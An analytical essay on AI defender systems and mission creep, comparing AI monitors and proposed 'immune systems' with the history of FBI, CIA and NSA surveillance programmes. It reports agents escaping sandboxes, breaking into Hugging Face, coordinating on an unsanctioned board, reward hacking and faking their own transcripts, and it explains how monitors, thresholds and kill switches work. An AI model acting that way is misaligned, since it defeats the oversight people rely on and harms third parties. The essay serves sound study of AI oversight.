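# Mission Creep and Oversight Failure in Defensive AI Systems

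## What defensive AI systems do and what powers they need

A defensive AI system, or AI defender, is built to detect, contain or disable other AI systems, or attacks that use them. Some AI defenders monitor a single company's AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human help. Others guard computer networks against intruders who use AI. A few proposed defenders would pursue an AI that had escaped its owner's control.

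Defensive AI systems all need wide access, speed and some freedom to act. Governments have long given similar powers to intelligence and security agencies, the best-documented examples of guardian institutions, which are bodies that hold exceptional powers in order to protect others. Those agencies have repeatedly used their powers on people, and for purposes, that nobody had openly approved. This drift is usually called mission creep. It tends to occur alongside a failure of oversight, in which the outsiders who should have caught the problem could not see or stop it. How far AI defenders run the same risk depends on what they do and what access they need to do it.

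### Three forms of AI defender

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) proposed "AI Guardians", a second layer of AI that checks whether a working system has strayed from its programmers' guidelines and brings it back if it has. The paper argued that these were needed mainly because such systems keep learning after release, and no person can follow the changes in real time. It sorted Guardians by job. An interrogator would work out why a company's drones keep crashing, and an auditor would check the treatment advice that hospital software gives for intensive care patients. A monitor in a self-driving car would keep the car from learning to speed from the human drivers around it. An enforcer would target a company, with sanctions that fall on people. It would warn a military contractor whose computers hackers keep breaking into and, if the contractor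 ignored the warnings, would alert its clients or suspend its security clearance.

Monitors are the form of defensive AI system that now exists at scale. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that monitors the company's own models for misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. The bottom layer consists of probes, small classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The layers above are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation and, at the top, human responders.

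OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after its agents escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), they were trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had, among other things, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the cases involved US government sites, though Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Agents in a UK AI Security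 Institute test also acted on the live internet without permission, and Bhushan's *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (2026) points out that they did not have to escape a sandbox to do so.

These incidents also raised demand for defenders outside the AI companies. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), security executives say businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. Many of these executives sell alternatives to those safeguards, so their view should be discounted somewhat.

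The second form is autonomous cyber-defence. The clearest public demonstration is the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems automatically found and patched software vulnerabilities. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) takes it as the model for a much larger "digital immune system" for the United States. In Nouri's account, American policy has relied on two pillars, keeping advanced chips from rivals and trusting developers to make their models safe, and defensive AI would be a third. Its models would learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it and contain threats, possibly before any human knew of them. One model might run in a power grid's control system and catch malicious code at a substation. Another would compare every order at a DNA synthesis company with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production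 on a match. Another would look for synthetic media and coordinated bots during a crisis.

Nouri asks for research funding, common standards, help for small utilities and schools, and a say for the people who run the systems at risk. Nouri also wants defensive AI systems to resist tampering and protect privacy, since they will take in sensitive information deep inside critical infrastructure. The proposal does not name a body to supervise how operators use them.

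The third form remains a proposal. *AI Immune System (AIS)*, which builds on a 2025 manifesto by the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, describes a distributed network in which AI systems continuously monitor one another and neutralise dangerous behaviour within 15 to 30 seconds. It is meant for a scenario in which a single deviant agent spreads across hundreds of systems in seconds. To stop such an agent, defenders would need access to those systems too, most of which would belong to somebody else. RAND, a US policy research institute, has also studied AI that hunts other AI.

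### Observing, classifying, deciding, acting

Whatever its form, an AI defender works in a cycle of four steps, and each step calls for a different kind of access.

A defensive AI system needs the right to read the data it monitors. OpenAI's probes need a connection to the system that runs the model, which only the model's operator can provide. The grid defender that Nouri describes needs the grid's live measurements, and the DNA screener needs every customer's order, including the harmless ones. A defender that looks for abnormal activity also needs a long record of normal activity, most of it from people who have done nothing wrong.

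Defenders face steady pressure to monitor agents more deeply. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) highlights METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakery, all of it small in scale, and METR could not rule out better attempts that it had missed. A defender that reads only what an agent writes may therefore be reading doctored evidence, which is a good argument for probes that look inside the model. Goodfire has built such probes to detect reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task by cheating. Monitoring at this depth takes a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

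Classifying turns what the defender has seen into a verdict, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran a fast classifier called Jev over 220,297 tool calls, the individual commands with which agents edit files or run programs. Jev gave 3,814 calls (1.73%) a danger score of 0.5 or more, the threshold for flagging, and nearly half of those scored below 0.55. A threshold of 0.45 would have flagged 6,828 calls and a threshold of 0.40 about 12,000, so a small change in one setting can triple the number of flagged calls even when the agents' behavior stays the same. Some flagged items will be false positives, which are harmless people, programs or messages mistaken for threats. Olickel found Jev useful but would not trust it to secure agents. Classifying requires examples to learn from and the authority to define a threat. That authority is easy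 to overlook because it can be set in a configuration file.

Deciding means choosing whether to ignore the flag, look further, wake an engineer or cut the connection. An investigating agent needs permission to pull in records beyond the ones that raised the alarm, so a flag on one job can expose others to inspection. Sometimes people decide in advance by writing a rule, and nobody weighs the individual case. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop seems sensible for a training run that should never touch the internet, since a mistaken stop wastes only computing time, but the same kind of rule would be far harder to defend at a hospital.

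To act, a defensive system needs the power to change or stop things. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops the models if the system goes down. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide. The AI Immune System proposal allows 15 to 30 seconds for detection and neutralisation together, which leaves no realistic time for a human decision.

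*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, and some of what agents do is irreversible. Designers therefore have a reason to let defenders act earlier, on weaker evidence.

### The case for AI defenders

Supporters of defensive AI first point to its speed. ICIT's *The Digital Immune System*, a white paper on a security vendor's website, holds that cyberattacks can now compromise critical infrastructure faster than humans can perceive or respond. Banks already accept this reasoning. As Nouri notes, their models flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, which no clerk could do.

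The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for using AI systems to observe and classify activity, but it provides little evidence on whether they should also act alone. The hack took days. OpenAI estimates, in a passage Henry quotes, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. If that estimate is right, a person had plenty of time to intervene but no working alarm to prompt them.

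The shortage of human readers is better documented. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 1.2 million fragments from the message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team used AI to read it all, spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, and had its limit raised from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR acknowledged that it had delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. No plausible number of extra staff could have read all the material from even this one incident.

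In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Kolt analyzes the problem using the economics of delegation, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent who knows more about the work. Monitoring narrows that knowledge gap but never closes it, because the principal usually hired the agent for skills the principal lacks. AI agents are even harder to monitor because they work at superhuman speed and scale and can act in ways nobody predicted. Asking people to supervise systems designed to outperform them is nearly self-contradictory. Kolt therefore calls using AI agents to monitor other AI agents "promising—though potentially perilous".

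One danger is that monitoring agents can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. They may also make people trust AI agents more, so that a failure does wider damage. Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not by itself penalise or prevent them. The obvious response to that limitation is to give the monitor power to intervene, which starts to turn Etzioni and Etzioni's monitor into their enforcer.

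The argument from open models starts from the fact that developers cannot recall them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy the model, strip out its safeguards and run it privately. Nouri sees no enforceable rules and no gatekeeper once that happens. CleverHans, a machine-learning security lab, has used a small model to build a prototype of an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, and concludes that there is no single defence against it. AI can also help defenders find flaws, but the security engineer who writes as ekr (2026) judged in July 2026 that the situation favoured attackers and might do so for some time. If a model cannot be recalled, its possible victims need protection where they are. That justifies putting defensive AI inside hospitals and power grids, but letting it pursue attackers across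 other people's networks needs a further argument.

*Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, the companion text to *AI Immune System*, argues that external human control is reaching its limits because AI benchmarks are failing and agents increasingly coordinate without human involvement. This argument may have some merit. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) likewise finds that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. But people who can no longer judge whether an agent is safe will have the same trouble judging the AI systems they use to defend against it.

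### Mandates, mission creep and abuse

A mandate is the stated purpose, targets and permitted means of a guardian institution or an AI defender. A monitor like OpenAI's, for example, might have the purpose of catching misaligned behaviour, the company's own models as its targets, and permission to read their activity, raise alarms and stop jobs. Any of these can grow, and people often call all such growth "mission creep", though the term is more useful with a narrower meaning.

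Some growth is openly authorised, meaning that those entitled to change the mandate do so publicly and give others a chance to object. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company was expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, citing the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model might have critical hacking ability. The expansion was public, even if one thinks it was unwise or that a company should not decide such matters alone.

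Mission creep happens when a system's targets, purposes or means grow beyond its mandate, or grow by stretching the mandate's wording, without a new and open decision. Suppose that a company's security staff use a monitor built to read AI agents' transcripts to find out which employee has been talking to a journalist. Leaks are a security matter, the monitor is a security tool, and the transcripts are already there. Everyone involved may be honest and may even be acting lawfully. If senior managers secretly ruled that the mandate had always covered leaks, this would still be mission creep, because nobody outside could contest the ruling.

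Deliberate abuse occurs when someone uses a guardian's powers in a way they know is improper, such as an administrator who opens the same transcripts to read a former partner's conversations. Access logs and dismissals are reasonable remedies for this, but they do little against mission creep, where the log shows an authorised person doing what a supervisor asked.

A defensive system's mandate can also be so broad from the start that mission creep would add little to it. The AI Immune System would cover catastrophic actions that humans carry out through AI as well as misbehaviour by AI itself, so if it blocked a person's work, it would be doing what its designers proposed. Nouri's immune system would range from power grids to social media posts. Reviewers of such designs should first examine the original grant of power.

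### Oversight and accountability

Oversight is supervision by someone outside the chain of command who can see what the guardian does and change it. Writing on AI often uses the word for a weaker standard. In *Regulating AI Agents*, meaningful human oversight requires that people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, a standard that an engineer at the company that owns the system can meet. Etzioni and Etzioni take a similar position when they ask who will guard the Guardians. They argue that every system should have an off switch and that the people who build and use the technology should have ultimate authority over it because they are responsible for it. Deploying a defensive system without this kind of control would be reckless, but control offers no protection when the people who hold it are the ones expanding the system's mandate.

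METR's investigation came closer to oversight. Its team worked on site at OpenAI for six days and read the agents' reasoning. But the team could not query the main model involved, as Henry notes. It could publish findings but not order changes.

Accountability means that after harm occurs, an identifiable person or body has to explain it, pay for it, or stop what caused it. An accountability gap exists when nobody can be made to do any of these. Good oversight does not guarantee accountability, because an inspector may see exactly how a false positive shut down a clinic's computers while the clinic still has no one to claim compensation from. Punishing a defensive AI system would achieve little. Kolt observes that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so fines and imprisonment would not obviously deter them, and building in such values could give an agent reasons to resist being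 switched off. Any penalty meant to deter has to fall on the people and companies that build, deploy and direct the system.

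## How security agencies outgrew their protective mandates

American intelligence agencies have left the fullest record of mission creep, largely because the Senate's Church Committee went through their files in 1975 and 1976. One of its reports, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), describes how programmes with limited goals, such as preventing violence or identifying foreign spies, consistently grew to take in the lawful activities of ordinary citizens. FBI headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, 65,000 of them opened in 1972. Army intelligence kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans, and once sent agents to a Halloween party for primary school children because a local "dissident" might be there.

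The Committee was looking for abuses, so its cases are better evidence of how mandates grow than of how often they do. But the documents are detailed enough for readers to follow several programmes step by step.

### COINTELPRO

COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program") grew out of the FBI's duty to deal with hostile foreign agents in the United States. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) recounts that the FBI had evidence that the American Communist Party had taken part in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s, and believed that Moscow still had uses for the party. In August 1956 its director, J. Edgar Hoover, approved a secret programme to disrupt the party from within. Informants stirred up the party's quarrels over Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin, and the FBI passed the names of underground members to the tax authorities.

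FBI witnesses said they turned to covert action because the Supreme Court had made it impossible to prosecute party members under the Smith Act, a law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. The Committee noted that the Smith Act rulings came in 1957, a year after the programme began, and suggested that the witnesses might have had another case in mind. Field offices had already been harassing the party for years whenever they saw an opening, and the 1956 decision put headquarters in charge of the practice.

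Until 1960 the FBI targeted Communist Party members. That March, headquarters told field offices to step up their efforts against communist infiltration of other organisations, which ranged from the NAACP, a leading civil rights group, to a local scout troop. Agents usually warned an organisation's leaders about the suspected communist, but the FBI increasingly targeted the organisation as well, typically by planting a news story about the communists in it. The FBI shifted its attention from party members to people allegedly under the party's influence, including Martin Luther King, and then to people who merely agreed with the party on an issue such as school integration.

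In October 1961 the FBI started a separate programme against the Socialist Workers Party, a Trotskyist party whose hostility to the Communists it had found useful. Nobody had evidence that the party was involved in espionage, and the FBI later conceded that it had never engaged in organised violence. In the letter that opened the programme, the FBI complained that the party ran candidates for public office and supported causes such as Castro's Cuba and racial integration in the South. The supervisor who handled the party at headquarters seems to have started the programme out of a sense of fairness. Asked to explain the choice, the head of the COINTELPRO unit answered, "I do not think that the Bureau discriminates against subversive organizations." The FBI approved only 45 actions against the party, but in targeting it the FBI abandoned the link to foreign spying that had justified COINTELPRO.

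The next target, the Ku Klux Klan, was more obviously dangerous. Klansmen had taken part in the murder of civil rights workers, local police often would not cooperate, and few federal laws applied. In September 1964 the FBI listed 17 Klan organisations and nine other hate groups, and with few exceptions it kept to that list. It did not target respectable right-wing organisations as it had respectable left-wing ones. Bureau officials credited their excellent informants for this precision and thought the Klan programme had worked well.

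The FBI again defined its targets loosely in August 1967, when, after a summer of riots, it began a programme against what it called "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups". Its first list of targets included King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was committed to nonviolence. The programme's section chief told the Committee that he could not explain this satisfactorily and that his section had inherited the target. He knew, and had told the Justice Department, that the Nation of Islam had stayed out of the riots, but he defended targeting it because of its "potential". By March 1968 the programme had spread from 23 field offices to 41. Headquarters now wanted to stop the rise of any "messiah" who could unify the movement and to keep its leaders from becoming respectable.

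The last programme, in 1968, had no definable target. The FBI opened it against the "New Left" after student unrest at Columbia University, and the agent who supervised it could describe the New Left only as "more or less an attitude". Its targets included the whole of Antioch College. Two students became targets because one carried an obscene sign at a protest against censorship and the other defended the protest in a letter. The FBI noted in its own file that the New Left did not appear to have inspired the demonstration. None of the FBI witnesses thought the programme had been generally effective, and they partly blamed its imprecise targeting.

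By the time the FBI shut COINTELPRO down in April 1971, after a burglary exposed it, headquarters had approved 2,370 of the 3,247 actions its offices had proposed. The Communist Party programme accounted for 1,388 of them, or 59%, but that share overstates how closely the FBI kept to its original target, because the programme also covered civil rights leaders and others who were not communists. About 18% of all approved actions were aimed directly at stopping people from speaking, teaching, publishing or meeting, and in the New Left programme the figure was 39%. Field offices reported at least four assaults as "results". A later search of their files found five further operations, including 37 actions against groups that wanted independence for Puerto Rico.

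### Operation CHAOS

The riots of 1967 also drew in the CIA, whose charter barred it from internal security work. President Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the unrest, and that August the agency's director, Richard Helms, set up a small group to find out. Eight years later, a presidential inquiry, the Rockefeller Commission, examined the group's work. *Special Operations Group*, the commission's chapter on what became known as Operation CHAOS, traces much of the trouble to the assignment itself. The CIA could not tell whether a foreigner was influencing an American activist without first learning the activist's identity and contacts.

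The group had its answer within three months, when Helms handed Johnson a study in November 1967 that found little sign of foreign involvement in the peace movement and no evidence of significant foreign money. Five days later the CIA began another study, of demonstration techniques around the world. "Restless Youth", a paper from 1968, concluded that student radicalism had its roots in alienation at home. Helms sent a copy to Henry Kissinger in February 1969, after Richard Nixon had taken office, and warned in the covering letter that the section on American students fell outside the CIA's charter.

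Nixon's staff did not accept the answer either. In June 1969 Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, wrote that earlier reports pointed to gaps in the CIA's collection, and gave the agency ten days to say how it would fill them. The CIA replied that it had found very little evidence of communist funding or training and none of communist direction. It then assigned more people to the work. In September Helms ordered every CIA directorate to support CHAOS, partly to quiet internal objections, and by October the operation had a case officer who could run its own agents.

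CHAOS received some of its material on Americans almost by accident. Another part of the CIA was training agents for missions abroad by having them enrol at American universities, make friends in the New Left and pick up its jargon, a process one officer called "reddening". The CIA recruited 23 people, of whom 11 finished. Their handlers repeatedly told them not to spy at home, but debriefed them on what they had seen, to test how accurately they could report. Copies of the reports went to CHAOS, which indexed whatever looked significant. Helms testified that he had not known about it.

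Over six years, CHAOS compiled about 13,000 files, including 7,200 on American citizens, and entered the names of more than 300,000 people and organisations in a computer index. Its staff, which grew to 52, wrote 3,000 memoranda for the FBI and 37 for the high officials whose question CHAOS was investigating. The main finding hardly changed after the first year.

### SHAMROCK and MINARET

The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, outgrew its mandate more slowly. In August 1945 the Army asked the three main international telegraph companies to keep sharing foreign governments' messages after the war. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the companies agreed on condition that the Attorney General would protect them from lawsuits and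 that the government would try to legalise the arrangement. They received further assurances in 1947 and 1949 and apparently never asked again. The NSA, founded in 1952, inherited the operation, codenamed SHAMROCK, and continued it until May 1975.

SHAMROCK's original purpose was to obtain the coded telegrams of certain foreign targets, but two of the three telegraph companies gave the NSA access to virtually all the international telegrams they carried for Americans. In the program's later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. The agency never told the companies that it was reading and passing on Americans' telegrams. Its instructions did not clearly allow it to do so. A National Security Council directive excluded "unencrypted written communications" from the NSA's work, though the agency maintained that the phrase referred to letters.

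Once the NSA had the telegrams, other agencies could ask it to search them using watch lists, the names and phrases that analysts used to select messages from SHAMROCK and the NSA's other sources. The lists from the early 1960s dealt with travel to Cuba and threats to the President, and few requests named Americans. On 20 October 1967, the Army's intelligence chief asked the NSA for anything it had on foreign influence over American "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official remembered the request as unprecedented. The NSA's director announced the next day that the agency would put extra effort into it, and the board that set the country's intelligence priorities never formally approved the request.

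In July 1969 the NSA gave this work a charter and a codename, MINARET. The charter dropped the requirement for a foreign connection and also covered Americans whose activities might lead to civil disturbances, which included anyone planning a large march. Staff had to keep the agency's name off the resulting reports. The NSA also asked some agencies that received watch list material to destroy or return it within two weeks, a precaution it did not take even with its most sensitive legitimate work.

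Between 1967 and 1973, about 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance list. The FBI supplied some 950 of them and the Secret Service about 180, while the NSA added 50 to 75 itself. The lists led to around 2,000 reports, excluding those from before the autumn of 1969, because the NSA had destroyed the earlier material. Most of the intercepted messages were personal and harmless. The Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters or control over them.

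When the Justice Department questioned the NSA's watch lists in 1973, the agency replied that it had picked up Americans' messages "as an incidental and unintended act" while intercepting foreign communications, even though it had been searching for those Americans by name. The idea of incidental collection later became central to the law that governs much American surveillance today.

### Section 702 and the reuse of stored data

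In 1978, largely in response to these disclosures, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping a suspected foreign agent inside the United States. Thirty years later Congress added Section 702, which removed the need for an individual order when the target was a foreigner abroad. As *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains, intelligence agencies could now compel American communications and cloud companies to hand over the calls, emails and other messages of non-Americans believed to be outside the country. The court approves certifications once a year that set the scope of the collection. The section lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under a certification the court approved in March.

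Section 702 forbids the agencies to target Americans, or to target a foreigner as a pretext for reading a particular American's messages. But if the NSA collects the inbox of an engineer in Karachi, it also collects the emails from the engineer's cousin in Chicago. Those emails then sit in a government database, where an analyst can retrieve them by searching for the cousin's name. The FBI would normally need a warrant to get the same emails from the cousin's provider, but the government has long argued that searching lawfully collected data needs no further permission from a judge.

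The rules on such searches loosened after the collection had begun. The NSA's first procedures barred it from searching the stored messages for Americans. In 2011 the court allowed such searches if they were likely to turn up foreign intelligence, a change the public learned of only in 2013, from documents Edward Snowden leaked. The FBI, which receives a small part of the collection, became by far the heaviest user. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the FBI ran up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' data in the year to November 2021. More than half of those, about 1.9 million, concerned foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure, and many of the search terms belonged to possible victims. Nouri wants AI defenders to do this kind of protective work, which involved looking up a huge number of people who were not suspected of anything.

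Other searches resembled those of the 1960s. In an April 2022 opinion, the surveillance court described an FBI search covering more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but only eight of the search terms were sufficiently connected to foreign influence activities. The FBI had also searched for 133 people arrested around the protests that followed George Floyd's murder in 2020. Later limits have sharply reduced the number of searches.

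Section 702's defenders see it as vital for preventing terrorist attacks and catching foreign spies, according to the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, argues that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. Whether searches of Section 702 data count as mission creep depends on the date. In 2011, the government widened the use of the data through a secret ruling, which fits the definition well. Congress renewed the law in 2018 and 2024. Even if those votes were mistaken, they were open decisions made after long debate about the searches.

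### Why the mandates grew

Five causes recur in these cases, and usually several of them were at work together.

An elastic definition of the threat did the most visible damage in COINTELPRO. In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone had told federal agents to investigate only conduct that the law forbids. The FBI of the 1960s instead targeted people under labels they could not disprove, such as "agitators", "rabblerousers" and "key activists", which the Church Committee collected from FBI files. In the Klan programme, the same officials used the same methods but worked from a list of named organisations, and the targeting barely spread. This is only one case, and the FBI's good informants may have mattered as much as the list did. The NSA's term "foreign intelligence" was also elastic, and meant whatever policymakers currently wanted to know. Huston, the aide who had pressed the CIA for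 more in 1969, later told the Church Committee that the danger was of moving from "the kid with a bomb" to one with a picket sign, and then to anyone with the wrong bumper sticker.

The agencies also kept data and found new uses for it. Section 702 is the clearest example, since collection could stay within its legal limits while agencies increasingly searched the data for information about Americans. In CHAOS, each study added names that the next one could use. The FBI used its files more harmfully. All five COINTELPRO programmes targeted groups that the Bureau was already investigating intensively, and agents used what they had learned about a marriage or a feud to decide where to apply pressure. Deleting the files would have stopped agents from using them this way, whatever their intentions.

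The NSA's MINARET program expanded as it took on new customers. The NSA had little reason to care about American protesters, but the FBI, the Secret Service and the Army did, and before 1973 the NSA generally left it to them to judge whether their requests were proper. Customers could also use the NSA for surveillance they could not lawfully carry out themselves. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to drug deals arranged from public telephones in New York but concluded that it could not legally tap the phones. It turned to the NSA, which monitored the international lines that carried the calls and so gained access to calls from cities all over the country. The bureau also gave the NSA the names of 450 Americans, which led to about 1,900 reports.

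The CIA joined the drug monitoring in late 1972 and pulled out within months, after deciding that the work was law enforcement, which its charter prohibited. The NSA, which had no charter from Congress, stopped in June 1973, influenced by the CIA's decision, but kept monitoring some of the same lines for foreign intelligence until 1975. The written prohibition seems to have helped in this case, but the same charter did not stop the CIA from running CHAOS when two presidents were asking for results.

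Pressure from political superiors was strongest in CHAOS, but it predated that programme. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's allowed agencies to gather political intelligence, and some asked for it. Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy, and Johnson had it compare senators' statements on Vietnam with the Communist Party line. Agencies could also expand without prompting from above. The Socialist Workers programme began with a supervisor at headquarters, and the Committee suspected some empire building in the FBI division that ran COINTELPRO. That division took over responsibility for the Klan in 1964 and for black nationalist groups in 1967.

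Finally, none of these programmes had a defined end point. The FBI investigated the NAACP for more than 25 years to see whether it had communist connections, although a report in the first year found that it tended to avoid them. When one field office concluded that an adviser to King was not a communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to keep investigating because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-communist. In CHAOS, the White House treated each negative finding as a sign that the CIA had not looked hard enough. Success did not end the work either. Communist Party membership fell throughout the 1960s, and once it dropped below a certain figure, Hoover classified the numbers. William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's intelligence division, believed Hoover did this to protect the Bureau's budget.

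It is hard to say which of these causes mattered most, because the agencies overlapped and faced the same wars, riots and presidents. The lack of a stopping point is probably the least appreciated. A vague definition or an insistent president can start a programme growing, but it will keep growing for decades only if no result counts as a reason to stop.

### The case for wider mandates

The agencies were responding to real dangers. The Church Committee accepted that intelligence work had prevented bombings and foreign spying. Frank Rafalko, who worked on CHAOS, defended it in a book that includes a 46-page list of bombings and threats from 1969 and 1970. A sympathetic review in The Washington Times (2011) found that Rafalko had convincingly answered the charge that the CIA had created a "Gestapo". The list shows why officials were frightened, but not that CHAOS stopped any of the bombings,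 and the operation's own reports repeatedly concluded that foreign powers were not directing the protesters.

The bipartisan 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, made a stronger argument. Its 2004 report described agencies that had held back too much. The NSA could have sought court orders to collect calls between people in the United States and suspected terrorist facilities in the Middle East. It did not, partly because it saw this as the FBI's job and partly because it did not want to be seen as targeting people in the United States. That caution was a legacy of the scandals over SHAMROCK and MINARET.

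The most painful example was the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon. By late August 2001 the FBI knew he had entered the country, and an experienced agent on the criminal side in New York wanted to join the search. An analyst at headquarters told him this was impossible because of "the wall", restrictions on passing intelligence to criminal investigators that had developed out of the 1978 surveillance law. The agent wrote back angrily that someday someone would die. The 9/11 Commission found that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched for Mihdhar under an existing criminal case, and the NSA had already cleared its information for him to use.

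Limits on an agency can also expand beyond their original scope. Officials had stretched the wall beyond its written terms, much as others had once stretched the watch lists, and for a similar reason. Nobody was sure what the rules said, and each office took the reading that seemed safest for itself. Anyone who wants to restrain a guardian institution should take this serious drawback into account. But Mihdhar was a named man with known links to al-Qaeda, and finding him was clearly within the FBI's mandate. An index of 300,000 names would have given the searchers more to read, so his case offers little support for one. It does support clear rules and faster sharing of information about specific suspects.

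The involvement of elected leaders also complicates the question of blame. Clarence Kelley, who later led the FBI, told the Church Committee that FBI staff had done what they felt the President, the Attorney General, Congress and the public expected of them. His claim has considerable merit. Two presidents pushed CHAOS forward, and from the late 1950s the FBI gave a House subcommittee briefing papers that described its programmes against the Communist Party and, later, the Klan in some detail. No member is on record as objecting. A security agency that felt free to ignore elected leaders would also be dangerous, so it is unfair to describe these programmes as simply the work of rogue officials.

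Political demand excuses some of the people involved more than it excuses the programmes. A president's private instruction is not an open decision, and it could not change the CIA's charter, which was an act of Congress. Helms knew this. In March 1968 he rejected a plan to plant agents in American protest groups because it appeared to exceed the agency's jurisdiction, and he expected an outcry once the public found out. Leaders also cannot be said to have approved what their agencies kept from them. The FBI could not show that it had told anyone outside the Bureau about three of its five programmes, and its disclosures about the other two left out the methods most likely to hurt people.

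The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to share far more information, but it also recommended that the executive branch be required to justify keeping each new power by showing that it actually improved security and that its use was adequately supervised. CHAOS would have struggled to meet the first requirement after November 1967.

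## How the scope of an AI defender expands

The FBI and the NSA expanded partly to protect budgets and advance careers, but an AI defender itself has neither motive. Elastic definitions, stored data and new customers can widen its scope without anyone's ambition, and these causes apply to AI almost unchanged. The main difference is the effort needed to take on a new target. The FBI had to write to its field offices, assign agents and open files, while the operator of an AI defender may only have to edit a line of text.

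### Which causes of mission creep apply to software

Every defender needs a definition of the threat, and companies face the same temptation as the FBI to write a loose one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) tells users that the company may prohibit using its tools for threats, terrorism and weapons development, but also for "illicit activity", which could cover most of the criminal law. A machine-learning classifier can make the definition looser still, because it learns from labelled examples, and what it treats as a threat depends on what the labellers marked rather than on the written policy. One advantage of software is that an auditor can run a classifier on thousands of test messages and find out fairly exactly what it flags, which nobody could do with Hoover's agents.

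Data reuse also carries over to AI defenders, and it gets faster. Section 702 showed how people find new reasons to search messages that were lawfully collected. If a company has kept last year's conversations, it can add a category to its monitor and run the new version over them within a day, which subjects people to a rule that did not exist when they wrote.

Once data exists, new parties ask for it. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 224 government requests for data other than the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, along with 75 requests for content and 10 emergency requests. In the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the figures were 620, 146 and 28. Requests for content nearly doubled in six months and requests for other data nearly tripled, though growth in the use of ChatGPT presumably explains some of the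 increase. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury before it discloses data. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests.

Political pressure reaches the software through the company that runs it. Expanding an AI defender's scope may also meet less internal resistance than expanding an agency's program. Helms had to quiet objections inside the CIA before he could expand CHAOS. When a classifier does the monitoring and needs few human reviewers, there are few people who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

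Budget-seeking and careerism are motives of the people around the model. A vendor can charge more for a defender that covers more threats, and a head of security who has to justify a team's cost will want impressive figures. Training could in principle produce something similar in the model. If developers reward a defender for every alert that a reviewer confirms, it may learn to favour the alerts that are easiest to confirm, which are probably those for common minor offences. This is a conjecture about incentives, though, and other causes are enough to explain why a defender's scope would grow.

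An AI defender also lacks a stopping point. When it finds nothing, its operator cannot easily tell whether the network is safe or the defender is missing threats, and either possibility looks like a reason to keep monitoring. Cost sets some limit. Deep monitoring of the kind OpenAI does is expensive, and a company under financial pressure may eventually question whether it is worth the money. But a small classifier costs so little that its operator may never review whether to keep it running.

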